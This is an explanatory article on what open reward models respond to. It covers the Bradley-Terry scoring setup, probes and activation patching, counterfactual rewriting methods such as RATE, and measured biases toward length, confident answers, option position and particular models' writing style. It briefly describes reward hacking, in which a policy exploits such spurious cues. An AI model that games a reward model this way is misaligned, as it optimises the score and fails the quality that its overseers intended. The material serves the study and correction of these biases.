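# What language-model reward models respond to: evidence from their internals

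## What a reward model computes, and what it means to respond to something

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score for the response's quality. Developers train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to train other language models, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern. OpenAI collected comparisons between responses, trained a reward model to predict which response its labelers would prefer, and then adjusted GPT-3 so that its responses scored higher.

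A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels don't record why a response was chosen. A reward model that reproduces them may have picked up the quality the raters cared about, such as correctness, or something that accompanied it in the data, such as length or a confident tone. This matters because the policy, the model that learns from the score, can exploit either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual term, reward hacking, for when a policy optimises an imperfect score and does badly by the standard that the score stood for. Researchers have long tested reward models from the outside by comparing their scores on selected texts. Work on what happens inside them is much rarer, as *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) points out, and most of it is recent.

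### From language model to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position every layer of the network produces an activation, a long vector of numbers. In an ordinary language model the final activation passes through an unembedding matrix, which turns it into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and those values determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove this matrix and install a linear head in its place: one weight vector w, of the same length as the activation, and usually a constant b. The score of response y to prompt x is then

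r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the final activation at the last token, usually a marker for the end of the text. The dot product multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Nadaf analysed, h and w each have 4,096 entries. The head reads the last position because each position in such a network can draw only on itself and the positions before it, so the last is the only one that can reflect the whole response. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all other positions, in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

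Training changes the head and the network beneath it together. The objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons that gives each item a hidden strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, this becomes

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

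and the loss for one pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). When both responses have the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The pressure on the gap equals one minus the predicted probability, so training pushes hardest on pairs in the wrong order and barely at all on pairs that the model already separates well.

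Most developers also ignore how strongly a rater preferred one response. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Llama 2 team used this information by adding a margin term to the loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the term after its benefits shrank with scale.

### Why a raw score has no absolute meaning

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change any predicted probability. The added amount can also vary by prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) formally defines two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), meaning they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the usual reinforcement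 learning objective.

Preference data therefore cannot distinguish a model that scores two answers to a chemistry question 3 and 1 from a model that scores them −7 and −9. Nor does a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another show that the first response is better. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over a dataset, but that is a convention. The constant b drops out of every comparison, leaving

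r_chosen − r_rejected = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

so the whole gap comes from the part of the difference in activations that lies along w.

Within one Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response, but the same gap can mean very different things in different models. Nadaf found average gaps between 4.5 and 9.4 on the Skywork model, depending on the type of pair, and between 0.02 and 0.10 on ArmoRM, an open model that combines 19 separate objectives into one score. A shift of half a point would be small in Skywork and very large in ArmoRM. Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.

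### How developers use the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use scores to select training examples and to label new preference pairs. Applying one score cutoff to all prompts is less justified than comparing responses to the same prompt, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how scores on different prompts relate.

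Generative judges also evaluate responses, but they keep the vocabulary output and give their verdict as text. In *GRAM* (2025), for example, a language model reads both responses and predicts the token "A" or "B". The generative models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique first and derive a score from it. A generative judge has no single vector w that turns an activation into a score, and its verdict can depend on the critique it has just written, so analyses built around w do not apply directly.

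A third design, the implicit reward model, computes a score from the probability that a language model assigns to the response, relative to a reference model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same data, starting models and loss to train both implicit models and models with a linear head. They found the implicit models less robust to paraphrased or translated responses, and traced this to a heavier reliance on particular tokens. What a reward model responds to therefore depends on how it computes the score as well as on the preference data.

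### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of these networks adds a contribution to a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. Attention sublayers bring in information from earlier positions, and the other sublayers (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Apart from a last normalisation step, the final activation is the sum of these contributions, so researchers can also split a score layer by layer.

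A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and the dot product of an activation with it measures how far the activation extends that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many high-level concepts as directions. The reward direction w is unusual because its role is known in advance. At the final layer, only movement along w changes the score. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions lie at right angles to w, so the final activation can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the score. In earlier layers, a direction's angle to w is less informative about its effect on the score, because later layers can turn movement in almost any direction into movement along w.

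An attribute is a property of the text, such as length or correctness. Researchers find its direction by fitting a probe, which is a simple classifier or a single direction used to predict the attribute from activations. Fein and colleagues use the difference of means. They average the final-layer activations at the last token for texts with the attribute, do the same for texts without it, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. For uncertainty, they compare answers that open with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with the same answers to the same questions opening with "The answer is". Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large dictionary of directions without labels.

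All of this requires access to a model's weights, and developers of frontier models keep their reward models closed. Most published internal studies therefore use open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Nadaf tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Fein and colleagues tested five models of at most that size, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built theirs on Llama-3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger open reward models exist, including the 70-billion-parameter ones in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It is mostly unknown whether findings from the small models hold for larger ones. Nadaf expects larger models to have more redundant pathways, which would make internal analysis harder, but has not tested this.

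### Association, encoding, effect and mediation

The statement that a reward model "responds to length" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. A toy case makes the differences visible. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, whatever the answer's length. An analyst runs it on 100 prompts, each with one long and one short answer. The long answer is correct for 80 prompts and the short answer for 40, as follows:

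| Long answer | Short answer | Number of prompts | Score gap (long minus short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 50 | +2 |
| correct | correct | 30 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 |
| wrong | correct | 10 | −2 |

*Association* means that the attribute and the score go together in a dataset. Here, long answers average 1.6 and short ones 0.8, and when the two scores differ, the long answer scores higher 50 times out of 60. Yet the model does not use length. The association exists because long answers in this dataset are more often correct, and it would disappear in a dataset where they were not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a similar overlap in real model responses, where length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) tend to occur together. A reward model that rewarded only one of them could therefore still show an association with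 both.

A model *encodes* an attribute if an analyst can read the attribute from the model's activations. Suppose the toy model's final activation is two numbers, c and l, where c is 1 for a correct answer and l is 1 for a long one. With w = (2, 0) and b = 0, the score is 2c. A probe on l identifies long answers without error, even though l has zero weight in the head.

Probes can also mislead about what the network encodes. If the activation held only c, a length probe could guess "long" for correct answers and "short" for wrong ones. It would be right for 80 long and 60 short answers, or 70% of the total, against 50% by chance, even though it detected only correctness. The difference of means has the same weakness. In the two-number model, long answers average (0.8, 1) and short ones (0.4, 0), so the supposed length direction is (0.4, 1). Its cosine with w is 0.37, which an analyst could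 easily take as a sign that the head rewards length. When the analyst compares only long and short answers that are equally correct, the direction becomes (0, 1) and the cosine falls to zero. Fein and colleagues guard against this problem by building their length probe from verbose and concise answers to the same mathematics question, all of them correct.

An attribute has an *effect* if changing only that attribute in the text changes the score. If the analyst rewrites all 200 answers to the other length without changing their correctness, no score changes, so length has no effect. Correcting a wrong answer without changing its length raises the score by 2. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and miss an effect because there is no association. If the model also subtracted 0.8 from every long answer, long and short answers would both average 0.8, so length would have no association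 with the score, but lengthening any short answer would still lower its score by 0.8. An effect does imply that the activations differ in some way with the attribute, since identical final activations receive identical scores, but a linear probe may not be able to detect the difference.

*Mediation*, the most specific of the four claims, means that a named internal part, such as a layer, a neuron or a direction, carries the effect. To test it, researchers run the model on two texts that differ only in the attribute, copy that part's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much of the score gap this closes. In the toy model, a long wrong answer has the activation (0, 1) and its corrected version has (1, 1). Copying c from the corrected version raises the wrong answer's score from 0 to 2, so c carries the entire effect of correctness. The number l encodes length perfectly but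 carries no effect of length, because length doesn't affect the score in this model.

In real networks this technique is called activation patching. Nadaf applies it to ordinary preference pairs. Copying a part's activation from the rejected response into the run on the chosen one tests whether the part is necessary for the higher score, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. But the responses in an ordinary pair differ in many attributes, so a large change in the score shows that the part matters to the gap between those two responses without identifying the attribute involved. Identifying it requires two texts that differ in only one attribute.

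## Measuring the effect of one attribute by rewriting the response

To measure how much length affects the score, researchers need two versions of a response that differ only in length. A dataset contains only one of them, so they ask a language model to write the other. Most of the difficulty is in dealing with errors in these rewrites.

### Average treatment effects

Statisticians describe this problem in the language of medical trials. Let A be an attribute with two values, 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let y(1) and y(0) be two versions of a response that are identical except in length. The average treatment effect is

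ATE = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

taken over all prompts and responses. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, also define two narrower averages. The effect on the treated (ATT) covers only the responses that were long to begin with, so it measures what they would lose by becoming short. The effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only the short ones and measures what they would gain by becoming long. The two can differ a lot. A reward model might add a full point when a one-line answer grows into a paragraph and barely react when an essay loses a page. A developer who worries that a policy will pad its short answers needs the ATU.

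Subtracting the average score of a dataset's short responses from the average score of its long ones can misstate the effect of length. Reber and colleagues call the result the naive estimate. For the toy model above it is 0.8, although length has no effect on that model's scores, because the long answers are more often correct. A larger dataset with the same pattern would reduce the random error in the estimate but not remove this bias.

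The naive estimate also combines scores from different prompts, although Bradley-Terry training doesn't give those scores a common zero point. If a model scores all coding answers higher than all small talk, and coding answers tend to be longer, the naive estimate counts part of that difference as an effect of length. The treatment effect avoids this by comparing two versions of a response to the same prompt.

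### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite responses using instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else." If GPT-4o had changed only the length, the difference in score between the original and the rewrite would have been the effect of length. But it also removed stray HTML tags when it shortened a film review, and it gave untidy forum posts clean formatting and a slightly formal tone. All of these changes may affect a reward model's score.

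RATE corrects for these changes with a second rewrite. If the original is short, GPT-4o first lengthens it and then shortens the lengthened version. The analyst scores both rewrites, subtracts the second score from the first and ignores the score of the original. Both texts now have GPT-4o's formatting and tone, and ideally they differ only in length. For a long original, GPT-4o shortens first and lengthens second. If Re(y, a) is a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value a, the estimate for one response is

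r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y is short

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if y is long

Averaging the first line over the short responses estimates the ATU, and averaging the second over the long ones estimates the ATT. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of short and long responses in the dataset.

A post from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language answers from an internet forum, illustrates the difference. The original was a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and ArmoRM scored it 0.134. The lengthened version scored 0.174, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer version (a single rewrite) gives length an effect of 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites (a double rewrite) gives 0.010. About three quarters of the increase remained after the response was shortened. Reber and colleagues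 print eight randomly drawn examples of this kind. With the single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With the double rewrite, it scores higher in five, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect, but the two methods also gave very different results on the full dataset.

To show why the errors cancel, Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts: the target attribute a, everything that a rewrite leaves alone (z, such as the topic), and everything that it may change by accident (s, such as grammar and word choice). They then make two assumptions. The first is that the score is a sum in which s has its own separate term:

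r = g(x, a, z) + k(x, s)

The second is that every rewrite, in either direction, replaces s with a fresh draw from the same distribution, which they describe as "GPT-like". Take a long original with style s₀. The first rewrite shortens it and has style s₁, and the second lengthens it again and has style s₂. The difference between their scores is

g(x, 1, z) − g(x, 0, z) + k(x, s₂) − k(x, s₁)

Since s₁ and s₂ come from the same distribution, the two k terms have the same average and cancel over many responses, though not within each one. This leaves g(x, 1, z) − g(x, 0, z), which is also the true effect, because y(1) and y(0) both have the original style s₀ and its term cancels. A single rewrite also leaves k(x, s₀) − k(x, s₁), which doesn't cancel if the reward model gives GPT-4o's style a higher score than the original writer's.

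Suppose length adds 0.2 to the reward and GPT-4o's style adds 1. The single rewrite then estimates the effect of length as 1.2 on short originals and −0.8 on long ones. If half of the originals are long, the errors cancel in the ATE. If 80% of the originals are short, the estimated ATE is 0.8, four times the true value. The double rewrite gives 0.2 in every case.

If the reward model instead rewards polish only in long responses, length still adds 0.2 to the reward among unpolished texts, but it adds 1.2 among polished ones. When the originals are unpolished, the true effect is 0.2, but RATE returns 1.2 because it compares polished rewrites. The first assumption fails because the effect of style depends on length. The 1.2 is correct for polished text, though not for the responses in the dataset. It is still informative, since a policy's responses probably resemble GPT-4o's writing more than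 a forum poster's.

The second assumption fails when adding an attribute and removing it have different side effects. If lengthening a response adds a fact, shortening it removes the fact, and the fact raises the reward by 0.5, then the two rewrites differ by a fact as well as by length. RATE then estimates the effect of length as 0.7 instead of 0.2. There is some evidence that the two directions differ in quality. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), which learns explanations of reward models from rewritten responses, GPT-5-mini rated plain rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one.

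### Tests and results

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on a case where they were fairly confident of the answer. They treated DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies text as positive or negative, as a reward model for positive film reviews. Because the classifier is accurate, they assumed that length has almost no effect on its output. They then drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect became large, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

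A second test used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness in this case, but it shouldn't change much when the analyst selects more responses that are both helpful and complex. The naive estimate rose as more of these responses were included, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. The single-rewrite estimate also stayed nearly constant, though it was somewhat less stable. This is good evidence for rewriting over comparing averages, but weaker evidence for the second rewrite, since a method with a constant error would also give stable estimates.

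Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three real, open reward models: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, NCSOFT's OffsetBias model and ArmoRM. FsfairX had a reputation for favoring long responses, and NCSOFT built its model to correct this and other biases. Because the models use different score scales, they divided each effect by the spread of the scores. The naive estimate overstated FsfairX's length bias compared with RATE. NCSOFT's model removed the bias that RATE measured, but this was a smaller improvement than the naive estimate suggests. RATE also showed that NCSOFT's model penalizes complexity, apparently as a side effect of the correction. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

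The method is cheap and needs no access to a model's internals. Rewriting each of 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. The method also works for judges that compare two responses, because the analyst can give the judge both rewrites at once.

### Changes that flip a preference

RATE estimates an average over many responses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, instead start from a reward model's preference between two responses and look for changes that would reverse it. They use 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in both responses. It then rewrites around those words, making the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute and, in a separate rewrite, the lower-scoring response better.

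The analyst compares each rewrite with the other original response. Jiang and colleagues call the rewrite a counterfactual if the model's ranking flips and a semifactual if it stays the same. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs whose ranking flips when the response is rewritten to change that attribute.

Rewriting each response to go against the original ranking makes flips much easier to find. On two datasets of short responses, the method found at least one flip for each response in 69% and 80% of pairs, compared with 22% and 21% when GPT-4o rewrote the responses without targeting any attribute. On HelpSteer2, whose responses are far longer, the method's figure was 33%, compared with 4% for the untargeted rewrites.

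Jiang and colleagues checked the flip rates against a known difference in training by comparing two reward models with the same 0.4-billion-parameter architecture. Only one had trained on a dataset about avoiding harmful answers. On pairs from that dataset, this model's preferences flipped most often when the rewrite made the chosen response more harmful, less neutral or less sensitive, or made it answer a question it had avoided. Its ranking of the attributes correlated only weakly with the other model's (0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1), while the rankings of two models without that training correlated at 0.68.

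The method can also reveal differences between models that rank the original pair the same way. On one prompt involving a phone number, both models preferred the response that protected the owner's privacy to one that tried to find information about the owner. In the model without harmlessness training, making the preferred response less assertive or less relevant flipped the ranking. In the other model, only the rewrites for sensitivity and informativeness did. But on a prompt about betting on dog fights, this second model's score for an evasive response rose when GPT-4o added disrespectful language or incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful rewrites in two models with 8 billion parameters.

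A flip rate is harder to interpret than a treatment effect. A change worth half a point flips a pair with a gap of 0.3 but not one with a gap of 3, so a model that separates its pairs widely will look insensitive. There is also no second rewrite to cancel the effect of GPT-4o's style. The instructions may also lead to changes beyond the attribute. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) prints a prompt, modeled on the one by Jiang and colleagues, that asks for a modified response that is better overall than its competitor, with no changes beyond the named attribute. When the ranking flips after such a rewrite, general improvement may be the cause.

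### Rewrites as training data

Rewrites can reveal that a reward model responds to the wrong attribute, and they can also be used to train it not to. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair, with the better version marked as chosen.

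Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites only approximate true counterfactuals. A clearer answer may also be longer, so these pairs alone could teach the reward model to favor length. Crome therefore also pairs the same answers, and those from the original preference data, with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the training target is a tie, a predicted preference of 50%. A model that favors length for its own sake would still score the longer answer higher, and the loss would penalize this. Developers don't need to know in advance which spurious attributes the model might exploit. Before training, they keep only the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

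On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Higher accuracy doesn't show that length has less effect, because a model could learn to give irrelevant answers equal scores and still favor long answers when the question is relevant. Crome also did better than the baselines on reWordBench, which tests reward models on reworded inputs and gives more direct evidence.

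Training on rewrites helped less in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned five already trained reward models on rewrites that changed surface attributes such as length, formatting and confidence. On pairs where the better response has the plainer style, accuracy rose by an average of 2 percentage points, and one model got slightly worse.

### Attributes that resist rewriting

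Length is difficult to change alone because extra words add content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applies RATE's double rewrite to five surface attributes, and its example for length shows the problem. The base response says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, gives jogging and cycling as examples, and mentions cortisol. If the longer version scores higher, the reward model may be responding to the added information rather than the length. A second rewrite that removes both doesn't separate their effects.

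An analyst could instead ask for pure repetition, but that measures the effect of repetition, and most long answers are not long because they repeat themselves. The effect of length therefore depends on what the added words contain. *DynaCF* (2026) takes the safer approach of shortening a response by cutting redundant text. It rejects versions that share too few words with the original or, in some domains, lose its numbers. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead ask people to judge 100 of the rewritten pairs for each attribute. If people also prefer the longer version, its higher score may be justified, whether the score comes from the length or the content.

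Changing the sentiment of a text can change whether it is true. In one example from Reber and colleagues, the original response lists what a degree in criminal justice enables a person to do. GPT-4o made the sentiment negative by listing what the degree makes a person *unable* to do, then made it positive again. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109. The double rewrite method takes the difference between the last two scores, 0.070, as the effect of positive sentiment, but the 0.039 may well reflect a penalty for a false statement. In another example, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" in a review that still gave the film 2 points, so the review contradicted itself.

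Other rewrites remove information that the second rewrite can't restore. A response in HelpSteer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. Asked for a less helpful version, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Asked to make this more helpful, it replied with a request for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness on this response's score as −0.007, although the original scored 0.117 more than the unhelpful rewrite. GPT-4o could not recover the summary because it saw only the text to be rewritten, not the prompt. Reber and colleagues name this as a limitation for attributes like helpfulness.

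The wording of the instruction also matters. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites, so they measure the effects of different attributes. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". It sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, and safety training can make language models less likely to follow an instruction to make a text less helpful. Reber and colleagues dealt with such cases by reading the output and revising the instructions, but human checks have limits too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether 282 rewritten claims still matched the originals. They accepted 82%, but their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and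 1 is perfect agreement).

Several designs try to control for the rewriting model's style without a second pass. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), which studies language models that review scientific papers, uses several rewriting models. Each model produces two versions of the same original, one for each direction of the attribute. Both versions have therefore been rewritten once by the same model, which avoids the losses that build up in a second rewrite. Using several models also lets the analyst check whether the effect depends on which one did the rewriting. Liu and colleagues use rewritten pairs to locate attributes inside the network, and for some attributes they subtract the change caused by a matched control rewrite. They also reserve one dimension of their learned representation for changes common to all rewrites, and check that lengthening and shortening have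 roughly opposite effects on the activations. These controls work for side effects that accompany rewriting in general. They would not correct for the false statement about the degree, which appeared and disappeared together with the negative sentiment.

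## Which surface cues reward models respond to

Developers have long known that reward models can favor long and confident answers, and many now choose their training data to prevent this. To see which of these problems remain, Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models. Three are from Skywork's second series and share a training procedure but build on different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, also builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The fifth, which OpenAssistant published in 2023, builds on the older DeBERTa.

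A change in the score can be correct or a mistake, so each test needs a norm, a statement of how a good reward model would behave.

### Length

Fein and colleagues measured length bias on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because a solution can be made longer without becoming less correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and they drew one correct and one incorrect solution from its attempts, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, to an average of 477 words. Under the norm, a reward model may score longer or shorter text higher in general, as long as it picks the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer rewrite.

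All five models violated it. The first two numeric columns below show the share of problems on which each model scored the correct solution higher. The last two show correlations between length and score on other data.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) | Correlation across RewardBench 2 | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
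| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa performs at chance when the two solutions have similar lengths. Its success when the correct solution is verbose is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes correctness, and it would probably have picked a long wrong solution just as often. The four newer models instead favor concise solutions. AllenAI's model picks the correct solution 81% of the time when that solution is concise, but barely more than half the time when it is verbose.

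Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to overcorrection, since Skywork and AllenAI curated their data to remove the preference for long responses. That is plausible, but Fein and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after the correction. The reversal could also be due to errors in the verbose solution. Only that version went through a rewrite, and the small language model that tripled its length may have introduced mistakes that a reward model should penalize.

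On RewardBench 2, a broad set of test prompts, all five models tended to give longer responses higher scores, including the four that penalized verbose math solutions. But these correlations pool responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero point. Fein and colleagues also had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions. The average size of the correlation between length and score was 0.32 when they pooled all the responses and 0.10 when they compared only responses to the same prompt. Most of the pooled association therefore came from differences between prompts, which don't matter to a developer picking the best of several responses to one prompt.

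On GSM8K, the same within-prompt comparison gave 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the other four. So the newer models show almost no preference for short solutions among ordinary ones. The penalty in the first test may apply only to solutions much longer than usual, or to something else the rewrite changed.

### Expressions of uncertainty

Hedging needs a more detailed norm, because a hedge can be useful. If the answer is wrong, "I'm not entirely sure" warns the reader. If it is right, the hedge only makes the answer less helpful. For a reward model that is capable of the task, Fein and colleagues therefore set the ranking

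r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

They tested it on four multiple-choice datasets: a version of GSM8K, MMLU's academic exam questions, BigBench's reasoning tasks, and PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable.

Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of comparisons. Under the norm, a wrong answer with a hedge should always score higher than the same answer without one, but with this model it did so in only 0.7% of cases on math and at most 10% on the other datasets.

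Fein and colleagues found that the three Skywork models penalized hedging about as much on questions they got wrong as on those they got right, which makes the penalty harder to defend. Even on questions they got wrong, the models preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI's model preferred the direct version in 85% of cases on questions it got right and 24% on those it got wrong. On math, it penalized hedging regardless of its own accuracy.

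In a second test, Fein and colleagues replaced the hedge with a label. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favor "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on the others. The rank correlation between the favored label and the model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI's model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

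The first test puts one stock phrase in front of a very short answer, so it may not predict how the models score a careful caveat in a page of medical advice. Training data can also make reward models favor hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful answers, includes a control model whose training pairs had longer and more hedged chosen responses. On the evaluation pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores (chosen minus rejected) and the difference in the number of hedge words rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. The responses were natural ones that may differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the hedges, but it suggests that penalizing hedging isn't a fixed property of reward models.

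### Answer position

The order of a question's options has no bearing on which one is right, so any effect of order is a mistake. Fein and colleagues placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and measured accuracy at each position. They summarise the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions as 2% to 28%, though the detailed results range from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on math. Among the newer models, the largest was 17.2, for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on math.

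They also removed the letters and listed the options in a sentence, with the correct one either first or last, so that only the prompt changed and the response stayed the same. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, by 37 points on math. The other models tended to do better when it came first. The size of this bias can vary by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap was 24 points on math but at most 3 on the other three datasets.

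### Resemblance to one model's writing

Developers often train reward models on responses that other language models wrote. Fein and colleagues suspected that reward models learn to favor the style of particular language models, and they built a measure of style from probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y, a language model m gives the score

s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

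This is higher when m finds the text more predictable. Dividing by bytes puts models that split text into different tokens on the same scale. But bland text is predictable to every language model, so they subtract the median score of the other models in a panel of ten:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s_p(x, y) over the other nine models p

Suppose a response is 1,000 bytes long and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns it a log-probability of −600, or −0.60 per byte. If the median for the other nine models is −0.70 per byte, then Δs is 0.10, and the text is more typical of Qwen than of the other models. Fein and colleagues calculated Δs for 4,800 responses to 2,400 real user prompts and measured its rank correlation with the reward scores.

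The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. Some correlations with individual language models were larger, and the highest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Squaring these values shows that roughly 1% of the variation in score rankings goes with the style measure at a correlation of 0.1, and 14% at 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Text typical of Llama-2-7B received lower scores from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) and higher scores from DeBERTa (0.16). The reward models did not always favor the language models they were built on, since Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with Qwen3-0.6B.

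The measure Fein and colleagues use can't establish their conclusion that style contaminates the rewards, because it compares natural responses without changing anything in them. Text that is unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better text, or belong to topics on which responses score highly. The analysis pools all 4,800 responses instead of comparing the two responses to each prompt, so differences between prompts can contribute to the correlations, as they did for length. The correlations hold with other formulas, other panels and other ways of normalizing the probabilities, which rules out a quirk of the formula but doesn't separate style from quality. The measure also requires a language model's token probabilities, so Fein and colleagues couldn't apply it to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose writing is common in preference data.

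### Searching for cues that nobody has listed

Each of these tests looks for a cue that researchers already suspected, so a reward model may also respond to cues that no one has thought to test. *reWordBench* (2025) gives reason to expect this, because minor changes to the input sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. A model that had only lost the relevant information would fall to chance, so below-chance accuracy suggests that something in the altered text favors the wrong response.

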